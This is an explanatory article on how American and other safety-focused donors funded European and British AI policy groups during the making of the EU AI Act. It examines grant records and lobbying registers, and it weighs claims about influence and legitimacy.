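# American philanthropic money in European AI Act lobbying and its critics

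## The laws, the donors and the three claims in dispute

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is a European Union regulation that sets rules for AI systems according to the risk they pose. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, and it entered into force in 2024. In the years between, several non-profit groups lobbied on the text because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and groups with the same worry advised the British government. American foundations and technology donors paid for much of this work. Critics say the money brought a foreign ideology into European law. Defenders say it paid for expertise to counter much larger corporate lobbies.

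### How the EU made the AI Act

Only the Commission, the EU's executive, can propose a law of this kind. The Council, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament then each adopt a position, and negotiators from the three institutions settle the final text in meetings called trilogues. These meetings are private, so it is hard to work out afterwards who got which provisions into a law.

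| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act |
| December 2022 | The Council adopts its position |
| June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position |
| December 2023 | The trilogue ends in a political agreement |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | The first bans apply |
| August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models apply |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the "digital omnibus" amendments |
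| July 2026 | The AI part of the omnibus becomes law |
| August 2026 | The Commission gains power to enforce the general-purpose duties |
| December 2027 and August 2028 | The postponed rules on high-risk systems apply |

The 2021 proposal sorted uses of AI into tiers, which remain in the law. The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary page on the current law, lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. The next tier, "high-risk", covers software that sorts job applications, marks exams or scores people for credit. These uses were the main concern of rights-based groups, meaning organisations that approach AI as an issue of discrimination, surveillance, consumer protection and fundamental rights.

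The proposal had no chapter on general-purpose AI (GPAI), the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks, such as those behind chatbots. *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing, recounts that the Council and Parliament added one. The chapter places extra duties on providers of the most capable models because of "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from such models. Groups worried about catastrophe fought hardest over this chapter, and because it was added after the proposal, it is the natural place to look for their influence. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, halfway through the process, and that would probably have put the subject on the agenda regardless of who was lobbying.

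Providers have had to meet the general-purpose duties since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice, published the month before, explains how they can do so. According to the European Parliament briefing, the Commission had not yet requested formal technical standards for these models by October 2026 and was pointing companies to the code instead. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office, the Commission body that handles enforcement, sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

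Meanwhile the EU has loosened other parts of the Act. The European AI & Society Fund's *Standing up for safeguards* (2026) explains that the digital omnibus consists of two proposals, one amending the AI Act and the other amending data and privacy laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation. Parliament approved the AI half in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postpones the high-risk rules to December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. It also bans AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The long delays therefore affect the rules that mattered most to rights-based groups, while the general-purpose duties, which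 mattered most to groups worried about catastrophe, keep their original start date. The data half is unfinished, and the Council of the EU agreed its position only on 21 October 2026, according to its *Digital rulebook* (2026).

Britain, outside the EU, passed no comparable law. In 2023 its government set up an expert taskforce on the most capable AI models, and that November it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, a state body that tests advanced models. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. Donor-funded groups were among those offering advice during this period.

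### Effective altruism and existential risk

Much of the money has some tie to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by evidence and calculation. A group of Oxford academics coined the name in 2011, according to Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, a scholarly history of this corner of philanthropy. (Campos also founded SaferAI, a French group in the same field, so the account comes partly from inside.)

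Effective altruists want to know what a gift changes, compared with what would have happened without it. Campos and Schiff give the example of Alice, who wins a grant for research that ten other teams are also pursuing. If those teams would have found the same results anyway, the grant achieved little, however good Alice's papers are. This reasoning leads some in the movement to fund global health or animal welfare, and others to fund work on existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

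The case for putting existential risk first rests on how many people could live in the future. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every later generation from existing. If those later lives count, even a small cut in the probability of extinction is worth a great deal. Advanced AI might cause extinction if a system more capable than people, with different aims, escaped their control, or if someone used such a system to build a biological weapon.

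People dispute each step. Some deny that people who may never exist have a claim on present spending. The probabilities are also very hard to estimate because extinction can happen only once, and Campos and Schiff concede that donors therefore get little feedback on whether their grants work. Others object to the people associated with the idea. Critics have called the field a near-monoculture, a charge Campos and Schiff trace partly to the "rationalist" community, an online subculture that grew up around the blog LessWrong and shaped much of the early work on AI risk.

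The worry now reaches well beyond that subculture. In 2023 the chief executives of the top AI companies and hundreds of professors signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An official or member of parliament who shares the worry may have got it from someone no donor pays. People who share it also disagree on policy. Campos and Schiff describe a lasting quarrel between those who want to work with companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and those who blame these companies for speeding up the danger and want a pause.

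### Who the donors are

Safety-focused donors are funders whose AI giving aims mainly at preventing catastrophic harm from advanced AI. The largest is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It reports directing more than $4 billion since 2014 across all its causes, of which AI is one (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of that money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They give through a foundation, Good Ventures, which has no staff of its own (Stanford PACS, *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*), and they rely on Coefficient Giving for research and advice. Campos and Schiff put Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk at $330 million by 2023, enough to make it the main funder in the field.

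*Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, Open Philanthropy's early account of its policy giving, covers grants up to 2020 and reports that the funder was unsure whether tighter rules in America and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk or increase it, for instance by giving an advantage to states with lower safety standards. It therefore does not read like a plan to regulate Europe. A footnote shows how such doubt lowers a grant's expected value. A $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing has an expected value of 40 units. If the grant also has a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of producing nothing, its expected value falls to 40 − 20, or 20 units, and each expected unit of benefit costs twice as much.

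For that reason the donor favoured research, advice to governments, and scholarships and career support for people who might go into AI policy. It also backed advocacy for a few aims it had come to trust, such as more work on how to gain assurance that an advanced system is safe. The document predates the Commission's proposal, and the donor's views may well have changed since. Still, it is evidence that the donor did not start with a fixed programme for European law.

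The Survival and Flourishing Fund, by contrast, organises grant rounds for other people's money. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026. For each round it recruits "recommenders", who estimate how much good extra money would do at each applicant. An algorithm then cycles through the recommenders, assigning money according to each one's estimates, to produce a table of proposed grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes a round with six recommenders and money from Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute. The fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) reports that twelve recommenders took part in 2025, three of whom chose to stay anonymous.

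The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is an American non-profit that lobbies in Brussels and makes grants to other groups. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015, soon after its founding. FLI's *About us*, on the AI Act website it runs, lists two priorities for Europe: the beneficial development of AI and the regulation of lethal autonomous weapons. The page also gives FLI's number in the EU Transparency Register, a public database where organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their staff, aims and funding. FLI has also received grants, including from Open Philanthropy between 2015 and 2018.

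The organisations that depend on this money include university institutes, think tanks, training programmes and advocacy groups, and only some of them lobby. Rights-based groups have philanthropic backers of their own. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations for such groups, has worked with 20 funders since 2020 and awarded €13.6 million across 27 countries.

Funding for the safety side may soon grow a great deal. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects fortunes made in AI to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. Only part of the money would go to AI policy, but more of the field's income would then come from people who got rich from the companies its members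 want governments to regulate.

### Whose money is "American money"?

"American philanthropic money" is a convenient phrase but often inaccurate. Tallinn is Estonian, and so an EU citizen. When he funds a Brussels group through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the fund is American but the money comes from a European. The largest known gift to FLI, a 2021 cryptocurrency donation, came from Vitalik Buterin, a Russian-born Canadian who co-founded the Ethereum network.

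American funding can also be hard to trace through grant records. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account whose host is listed as the giver, so the person directing the gift can stay unnamed. If an American foundation pays part of a British institute's core budget, the institute's later work in Brussels appears under a British name.

Even for a single grant, the owner of the wealth, the body that makes the payment and the people who choose the recipient may come from different countries. At Coefficient Giving, the biggest donor, all of them are mostly American, so the label "American" has some basis. But each grant needs to be checked before the label is applied to it.

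### Three claims that the debate runs together

People who argue about this money tend to make three claims at once: that it reached groups working on European and British policy, that it changed law or policy, and that this kind of influence is illegitimate. Each claim needs different evidence, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the others.

The payments are mostly documented. Donors publish grants, lobby groups declare income in the Transparency Register, and journalists have followed the links between them. Few defenders dispute that the payments were made. But the records often don't show how much of the money went to policy work, because a general support grant funds a whole organisation rather than a named project such as work on the AI Act. Even the donor may not know the share. When Open Philanthropy listed its AI governance grants, it sorted them by the portion that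 supported governance work (under 35%, 35% to 90%, over 90%) and described the estimates as guesses.

Showing that the money changed anything is much harder. The useful evidence is the sequence of legislative drafts, compared with what grantees asked for, along with data on who met whom and press reports on who advised whom. But a match between a group's request and the final text proves little if companies, governments or other campaigners wanted the same clause, or if lawmakers would have added it anyway because of ChatGPT. Alice's grant raised the same problem. Donors who judge their own giving by what would have happened without it can hardly object when critics and historians apply the same test. Experiments can test one narrower effect, whether talk of extinction draws people's concern away from harms that AI already causes.

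Personal connections raise a similar difficulty. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's named recommenders in 2025, chairs the Scientific Panel that advises on the Act, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which FLI publishes. Donors and regulators evidently draw on the same small pool of experts. This overlap is evidence of access, but it doesn't show whether any rule would be different without the donors.

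Whether this funding is legitimate is partly a question of values, so grant data alone cannot settle it. Laws on foreign influence offer one standard, though conduct can be lawful and still objectionable. Another standard is comparison with other funders. Anyone who objects to Coefficient Giving's money, but not to a technology company's lobbying budget or to the foundations behind rights-based groups, needs to explain the difference. Disclosure also matters, because a hidden attempt to sway a law may be wrong even if it fails, while an open and successful one may be ordinary politics. Whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe is a separate question, and the answer does not depend on who paid for the research.

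## What donors' grant records show

Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and FLI all publish lists of grants with the donor, recipient, amount and approximate date. The lists overlap, so it is easy to count one gift twice.

### What each donor publishes

Coefficient Giving's public grants database goes back to its years as Open Philanthropy. Each entry has a title, recipient, focus area, amount and date, and usually a short description. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* is typical. It gives the size and length of a grant to a British think tank that advises governments on extreme risks, and lists the grant under both AI and biosecurity. It doesn't explain why the donor chose this group or what the group planned to do. The donor used to explain more. When Open Philanthropy gave FLI $100,000 in 2016, it published its reasons and some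 reservations about FLI's plans.

The donor also revises old entries. After an update in March 2024, Open Philanthropy's website listed a 2023 grant to the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research institute, as $1.5 million. The website of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the same grant as $3 million, following an update that July. A total based on the earlier figure would therefore understate the grant. The two websites also list many of the same grants. For example, both have a page titled *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support* for the same gift, so adding the two lists together would count it twice.

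The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes a list of the grants it has recommended since 2019. The list gives the source of the money, the recipient, the amount, the purpose and the charity that receives the payment. Small groups often rely on a larger charity to take in donations. Tallinn's gifts to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience were paid to the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2021 and 2022, when the think tank was listed as Alpenglow, and later to Founders Pledge, another charity. Searching either charity's income for Tallinn's name would not reveal that a policy think tank was the beneficiary.

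Some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's early entries give the source only as its donor-advised fund. The person behind that account is known to be Tallinn, because the fund explains that its first $2 million or so came from a Californian charity he had funded. The fund's main round for 2026 grew to an expected $63.6 million, more than twice the top of its own estimate, and its sources include Moskovitz, the largest donor behind Coefficient Giving, for the first time.

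The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has the patchiest records. It describes its *2025 Grants* page as highlights covering "some of the institutional grants" for the year, and it uses the same wording on the pages for earlier years. *2024 Grants* lists six grants but omits a $120,000 gift to The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance in the United States and Europe. FLI announced that gift in April 2024 on a separate page, *The Future Society* (2024). FLI can also publish details late. It did not post *Talos Network* (2026), which gives the amount of a 2025 grant for a European policy fellowship, until July 2026. A grant's absence from FLI's lists is therefore weak evidence that FLI did not make it.

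Money becomes harder to follow when one fund gives to another. In the second half of 2021, Tallinn gave $1.4 million to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants related to existential risk. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's report on the sixteen months to that date, counted 327 grantees. Of these, 52 asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants, which totaled $1.41 million. They made up about a sixth of the grantees and received a little over a tenth of the money. This leaves some of the final recipients of Tallinn's gift undisclosed, though people may want privacy for ordinary reasons, and there is no sign that these grantees were lobbyists.

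### Grants to European and British groups

The table lists grants made since 2020 that the donors themselves have published. It leaves out matching offers because a group receives that money only if it raises more elsewhere. "Tallinn and others" covers gifts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list from Tallinn, Moskovitz, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb and the fund's own account.

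That list also includes two 2023 gifts from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), of $769,000 and $365,000. FLI announced the same gifts separately, in its *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023) and *The Future Society* (2023), so the table counts them once, under FLI.

The recipients do different kinds of work. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* says that GovAI does research and prepares people for careers in AI governance. SaferAI and the French Center for AI Safety are French, Pour Demain is a Swiss think tank, and Apollo Research is a British organisation that tests AI models. The Talos Network prepares people for jobs in European AI policy. Good Ventures' *Training for Good — Operating Costs and EU Tech Policy Fellowship* describes a seven-month programme with a similar aim. Good Ventures' *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change — AI Governance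 Initiatives* records funding for specific activities at the institute, which the former British prime minister founded.

| Recipient | Donor | Dates and amounts | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | Tallinn and others | 2020: $197,000; 2022: $84,000; 2023: $11,000; 2024: $97,000; 2025: $336,000; 2026: $319,000 | General support |
| The Future Society | Future of Life Institute | 2023: $365,000; 2024: $120,000 | General support |
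| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Tallinn and others | 2021: $1,898,000; 2022: $908,000; 2023: $60,000; 2024: $1,083,000; 2025: $527,000; 2026: $432,000 | General support |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Future of Life Institute | 2023: $769,000 | General support |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Open Philanthropy | August 2024: £4,000,000 over three years | General support |
| GovAI | Tallinn and others | 2021: $861,000; 2023: $121,000; 2025: $60,000; 2026: $552,000 | General support |
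| GovAI | Open Philanthropy | 2020 to February 2025: $12,994,152 in ten grants | About $9.9 million for general support; most of the rest for bringing people into the field |
| GovAI | Good Ventures | June 2025: $2,800,000 | General support |
| SaferAI | Tallinn | 2022: $214,000; 2024: $95,000; 2025: $200,000 | General support |
| Apollo Research | Tallinn and others | 2023: $643,000; 2024: $251,000; 2026: $315,000 | General support; in 2026, for work on AI scheming and governance |
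| Pour Demain | Tallinn | 2024: $70,000 | General support |
| French Center for AI Safety | Tallinn | 2024: $48,000; 2026: $145,000 | General support |
| Talos Network | Tallinn | 2024: $123,000 | General support |
| Talos Network | Open Philanthropy | July 2024: $662,378; later: $1,493,840 in two grants | General support |
| Talos Network | Future of Life Institute | 2025: $129,000 | Fellowship for European policy careers |
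| Training for Good | Good Ventures | January 2025: $461,069 in two grants | EU Tech Policy Fellowship and operating costs |
| Tony Blair Institute | Good Ventures | November 2024: $636,000 over two years | AI governance papers, roundtables and policy briefings |

These grants establish that safety-focused donors supported the field in Europe and Britain, often for years at a time. The best-documented example is Open Philanthropy's support for GovAI, which totaled at least $15.8 million by June 2025. The true figure is higher, because the June entry mentions a May grant that is missing from the earlier list of ten. But GovAI is a research institute with an international subject, so the whole sum should not be counted as spending on British or European policy.

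The table's grants to the Talos Network, Training for Good, Pour Demain and the French Center for AI Safety all date from 2024 or later, after negotiators had reached political agreement on the AI Act. The money could still have affected the code of practice or the supply of candidates for AI Office jobs. Earlier grants to these groups may exist.

The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, is not on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. It may still have received money by other routes, and its declaration in the EU Transparency Register is a better place to look for its donors. The list does include a gift unusually close to legislators, the $171,000 that Tallinn gave in 2021 to the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, a cross-party group in the British Parliament. The gift's stated purpose is general support, with no mention of AI. The list also includes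 Tallinn's grants to a few rights-based groups, such as AI Forensics and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law.

Adding up the table would not give a meaningful total. FLI publishes only part of its giving, and no entry separates a group's European work from its work elsewhere. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists recommendations, which may differ from what a donor pays. A fuller count could also include the same dollars twice if it added both what a group received and what it later gave away. FLI, for example, makes grants but also received $176,000 from Open Philanthropy in 2020, as well as gifts from Tallinn.

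### The £4 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience

Open Philanthropy awarded the largest single grant in the table in August 2024, after the events that critics usually focus on. It gave the Centre for Long-Term Resilience £4 million (about $5.1 million) and offered to match other donors' gifts pound for pound, up to a further £3 million. The think tank announced the funding on 10 October in a post preserved by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work about the field.

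The grant was made in August 2024, nine months after the Bletchley summit and eight months after the deal on the AI Act, so it can't have paid for work on the summit or the text of the Act. It could have paid for later work on British policy or on the EU's code of practice. It is unclear how much of the money, if any, went to AI, because the think tank also works on biosecurity and the donor did not divide the sum between the two subjects.

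Other donors had been supporting the group for years. Tallinn gave $2.8 million in 2021 and 2022, early enough to pay for work before Bletchley. EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an entry in the effective altruism community's online encyclopedia, lists $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund, another grantmaker in the movement. Citing the think tank's 2022 annual report, it also lists $100,000 from the Powoki Foundation and more than £1 million from a private foundation that it does not name.

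FLI published its $769,000 grant on 6 December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit, but may have approved it, or even paid it, some time before. Since FLI gives only the publication date, it is unclear from its page whether any of the money was available for work on the summit.

It is fair to say that safety-focused donors funded the Centre for Long-Term Resilience before Bletchley, but the evidence is money from Tallinn, an Estonian, rather than the later £4 million grant. That grant was not a big change in scale. Spread over three years, it comes to about $1.7 million a year, and Tallinn gave $1.9 million in 2021 alone. It was also probably Open Philanthropy's first direct grant to the group. The donor normally mentions earlier support when describing a repeat grant, as Good Ventures' description of the second round for the Talos Network does, but it did not do so here.

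A donor may influence a group before paying it anything, if the group adjusts its work in the hope of a grant. Showing this would require letters, applications or testimony from people involved, and donors publish none of these.

### European policy grants that were not about AI

Grant titles can mislead as badly as dates. In 2022 Open Philanthropy made two grants called "European Policy Research and Advocacy" to the Effective Altruism Foundation, for $697,268 in January and $200,000 in April. They are easy to mistake for AI Act funding because the donor is the biggest in the field, the recipient has effective altruism in its name, the work is European advocacy, and the Act was before Parliament and the Council at the time.

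Neither grant was for AI. The larger one was for research on development aid, according to the donor's description reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research and Advocacy (January 2022)*. The smaller one was for biosecurity, according to the description in Longterm Wiki's *Effective Altruism Foundation — European Policy Research and Advocacy (April 2022)*. Open Philanthropy also listed development aid as the subject of the first grant in the series, which was for $15,358, and filed that grant under global health.

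The table's grants to The Future Society and SaferAI, two groups with a presence in the EU, total $871,000 through the end of 2023. Mistakenly including the two 2022 grants to the Effective Altruism Foundation, which come to $897,268, would more than double that total.

In this case, reading the description is enough to catch the error. It is harder to avoid missing a grant that did fund work on the AI Act. A grant to The Future Society may have paid for months of work in Brussels, but because it was for general support, neither its title nor its description would mention the Act. None of the stated purposes in the table mentions it.

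### Why general support hides the lobbying share

Even complete accounts might not show how much of one donor's general support went to lobbying, because money from different donors is interchangeable once pooled.

Suppose a think tank spends €1 million a year, including €200,000 on lobbying, and two donors each give it €500,000 in general support. Dividing every activity in proportion to the gifts makes the first donor responsible for €100,000 of lobbying. Another method is to ask what would have happened without that donor's gift. If the think tank would have cut its research and kept all its lobbyists, the donor added nothing to the lobbying. If it would have dismissed the lobbyists first, the donor added the full €200,000. The accounts can't show which is true, because the think tank never had to choose what to cut.

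*University of Cambridge*, from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), records a $1 million grant to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The grant helped the centre fund a five-year post for a new director. FLI's *2022 Grants* lists the centre's work that year: 24 publications, a conference, public engagement, and advice to governments and international bodies, including Britain and the EU. The advice covered pandemics and nuclear risks as well as AI. Because a director supports all of this work, it is unclear what share of the post to count as AI lobbying.

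Donors sometimes record a narrower plan. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave GovAI $450,000 and labelled it general support, but noted that the institute intended to use it for visits by three researchers. Such a note is useful evidence of how the money was first used, though it does not bind the recipient. A grantee with "safety" in its name does not necessarily do policy work. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* records £1,268,000 for a charity that mainly provides a research centre and other support for people working on AI safety in London.

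Project grants are more informative, as with the Tony Blair Institute's papers, roundtables and briefings. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was more explicit still about a 2023 grant to the Center for Humane Technology. FLI's *2023 Grants* lists the purpose as "AI-related policy work and messaging cohesion within the AI xrisk community", where "xrisk" is short for existential risk. This is good evidence that FLI was willing to pay for coordinated messaging, although the recipient is American and the stated purpose does not mention European law. Even a project grant's effect is somewhat uncertain, because if a donor pays for research that a group would have done anyway, the group can move its own money from research to lobbying.

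General support also complicates the charge that donors dictate what their grantees argue for. A donor who lets the recipient decide how to spend the money has less formal control than one who orders a particular campaign. But a group that depends on one donor for its next grant may avoid positions the donor dislikes, whatever the current grant allows. The published records show this dependence only partly, since they list the gifts but not the recipient's whole income. The recipient's own declarations are the better source for that and for how much it spends on lobbying.

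## What lobbying registers show

Grant lists show only what donors choose to publish. Lobbying registers place the duty to disclose on the organisations that lobby, so they can reveal donors who publish nothing. They also indicate roughly how much a group lobbies. The EU, Germany and Britain each run a register, but their disclosure rules differ widely.

### What each register asks for

The EU Transparency Register covers organisations that try to influence the Commission, the Parliament or the Council through their own staff or hired consultants. Registration is formally voluntary, but a group must register before its representatives can meet a commissioner or hold a long-term pass to the Parliament. An institute such as GovAI can publish a paper on the AI Act without registering.

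A register entry lists the organisation's aims, the EU laws it tracks, the number of people who lobby for it and the share of working time each spends lobbying. These shares add up to a "full-time equivalent", so two people who each lobby half-time count as one post.

The financial information an organisation discloses depends on whether it represents commercial interests. A company or trade association estimates its annual spending on EU lobbying. Since 20 September 2021, an organisation that declares itself non-commercial has not had to give this estimate. Instead, it gives its total budget and names any contributor who supplied more than 10% of that budget, if the contribution was above €10,000.

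LobbyFacts, a website run by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, copies the register and keeps old entries that the official site no longer shows. It objects to the 2021 change because readers may wrongly compare the two kinds of figure. A think tank's total budget includes research, rent and conferences, while a company's figure covers only lobbying.

LobbyFacts also includes the meetings that the Commission publishes. Until the end of 2024, these were meetings with commissioners, their political advisers (known as cabinets) and directors-general, the most senior civil servants. Since January 2025, the Commission has also published meetings with other managers, so a group's count can rise even if its access hasn't changed.

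| | EU | Germany | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers | In-house and consultant lobbyists who want certain kinds of access | In-house and consultant lobbyists above a set level of activity | Consultants who lobby for paying clients |
| Lobbying costs | Required only from bodies with commercial interests | Required, in bands of €10,000 | Not required |
| Donors | Non-commercial bodies name those above 10% of budget and €10,000 | Named if above 10% of all donations and €10,000 | Not required |
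| Subject of lobbying | EU laws followed | Laws followed, with a short statement of aims | Not required |

In all three, registrants supply the information themselves. LobbyFacts wants the EU register to become legally binding, with effective penalties for inaccurate entries.

### The Future Society's 2023 entry

The Future Society first registered in September 2018. Its entry as of September 2024 covers the 2023 financial year, when negotiators were settling the AI Act's final text. The group gave an address in Boston for both its head office and its EU office. It declared four lobbyists, one at 75% of working time, two at 50% and one at 25%, equivalent to two full-time posts. That total includes time spent on research and interviews about EU rules, so staff probably spent less time than this talking to officials.

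It declared no lobbying costs, as the rules allow, but it did give its total budget, €1,990,992, and five contributors.

| Contributor | Amount | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 | 37.7% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 | 18.9% |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 | 18.3% |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 | 13.8% |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 | 7.8% |
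| All five | €1,921,000 | 96.5% |

The Future Society disclosed funding from the McGovern Foundation, an American funder of AI and data projects. The foundation gave less than a tenth of the group's budget, so the group could have left it out.

The total for the five contributors is uncertain. The Future Society also reported that sponsors of its annual conference, the Athens Roundtable, provide about 10% to 12.5% of its yearly revenue, but the five contributions leave only 3.5% of the budget for everyone else. A currency error might explain the discrepancy. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists FLI's 2023 gift as $365,000, while The Future Society lists it as €365,000. If The Future Society entered the dollar amounts of all five gifts as euros without converting them, the gifts were worth about €1.78 million at the average 2023 exchange rate, or 89% of the budget. That would leave 11%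 for the sponsors, which fits the group's estimate. Either way, the five donors supplied around nine-tenths of the budget or more.

The share from safety-focused donors is much harder to work out. FLI is clearly one such donor and gave 18%. If similar donors were also behind DALHAP and the gift from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, the combined share would be 75%. The entry does not show which figure is closer to the truth.

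The entry is more useful on access. By September 2024 the Commission had published seven high-level meetings with The Future Society. Two have the same date, official and subject, and differ only in the portfolio listed, so there were probably six. All were with members of commissioners' cabinets. Three were video calls about the AI Act in October and November 2023, during the trilogue, when the final text was still being negotiated. Two more, in March and June 2024, were about implementing the Act. The published subject lines are only a few words long, so it is unclear what the group asked for or how the officials responded. The list also leaves out meetings with lower-ranking Commission staff.

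### The holding company and the community foundation

DALHAP Investments Limited was The Future Society's largest contributor in 2023, at €750,000, but the register entry gives no owner, address or country for it. EU rules require the contributor's name, but not the person behind the money. No gift of that size to The Future Society appears on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list or among the grants that FLI has announced. The name alone is not enough evidence to count the donation as American or effective altruist money. Company records might identify the owner, but how much they disclose depends on where the company is incorporated.

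A register entry that names the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a well-known Californian charity, may not show who chose the grant. Community foundations host donor-advised funds. A donor who pays into one takes the tax deduction immediately and gives up legal ownership of the money, but can later recommend grants, which the foundation usually approves and pays. The recipient can then accurately list the foundation as its contributor, even if it knows which donor recommended the grant.

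Safety-focused donors use this community foundation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund keeps a donor-advised fund there under its own name, and sometimes sends grants through other donor-advised funds. The Lightcone Foundation, which is closely tied to FLI, paid the community foundation $10 million in 2022 to set up its own account, according to Lightcone's tax return as reproduced by Siviq, a website that publishes data on American non-profits. But the community foundation also hosts accounts for many donors with no interest in AI risk, so its name is a reason to look further but doesn't show that the money came from a safety-focused donor.

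Matching the amounts does not identify the donor either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists no gift of $377,000 to The Future Society in 2022 or 2023. It lists two gifts from the second half of 2023 that total $376,000, but $365,000 of that came from FLI, which The Future Society declared separately, so the near match is probably a coincidence.

The same difficulty arises with the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), the Brussels think tank missing from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list. CFG's *Our funding* lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation among the supporters of particular programmes. Most of the other names are easier to interpret. The Tanka Foundation and the Dreamery Foundation provided the seed money, which covers basic costs for five years. Dreamery is part of the European philanthropy of CFG's co-founder Steven Schuurman. The Powoki Foundation gives general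 support. CFG's basic funding is therefore at least partly European, whatever the source of the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's money.

People use donor-advised funds for ordinary reasons, such as giving away shares that have risen in value or avoiding the cost of running a foundation. A donor can also use one openly, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did when it publicly listed its account's 2020 gift of $37,000 to The Future Society. If a donor does not disclose a gift, the register can leave a gap, because recipients have to name only the body that made the payment. Requiring them to name the adviser behind a large gift, where they know it, would close much of that gap but take away some donors' privacy.

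### FLI's entries in Brussels and Berlin

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined the EU register in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Its entry for 2024 lists €446,619, 3.25 full-time equivalents and seven high-level Commission meetings. The €446,619 probably covers only FLI's EU work. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* put its total spending that year at $17.4 million. The register figure is less than 3% of that, and it works out at about €137,000 per full-time equivalent, which is believable for salaries, travel and office costs.

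At the same rate of €137,000 per post, The Future Society would have left out roughly €275,000 for two posts, or 14% of its 2023 budget. The real figure could be well above or below this, since pay and overheads differ between organisations, but the estimate is a better guide than the full €2 million budget.

Germany's register covers lobbying of the federal parliament (the Bundestag) and the federal government. FLI has been on it since January 2022. FLI's German entries for 2024 and 2025 look odd beside its entry in the EU register.

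| FLI's German entry | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on lobbying | €40,001 to €50,000 | €0 |
| Full-time equivalents | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Total donations received | about €20.3 million | about €38.5 million |
| Of which from the Lightcone Foundation | about €20.2 million | about €38.5 million |

The €38.5 million in donations is FLI's worldwide income, while the zero for lobbying costs covers only German federal politics. FLI could therefore spend several hundred thousand euros a year in Brussels, and much more on grants and American campaigns, and still correctly enter zero for Berlin. The 2024 figures fit this explanation, with 0.08 of a full-time post for German lobbying (about four weeks' work by one person) and more than three full-time posts for the EU.

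FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025 support the income figure, recording contributions of $45.2 million, or about €38.5 million at the year-end exchange rate. FLI spent $46.2 million, including $26.7 million on grants to other charities, $5.8 million on marketing and communications and $5 million on payroll. The accounts don't list lobbying separately, so they cannot confirm the zero figure for lobbying.

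The 2025 entry for the Future of Life Institute (FLI) still names three people who lobby for it in Germany and describes occasional events and meetings with members of the Bundestag. The 2024 entry contains the same description word for word, so FLI may simply have carried it over. FLI's executive director also sits on the boards of several separate non-profits, including Future of Life Europe and Future of Life Action and Research, whose lobbying would not necessarily appear under FLI's name.

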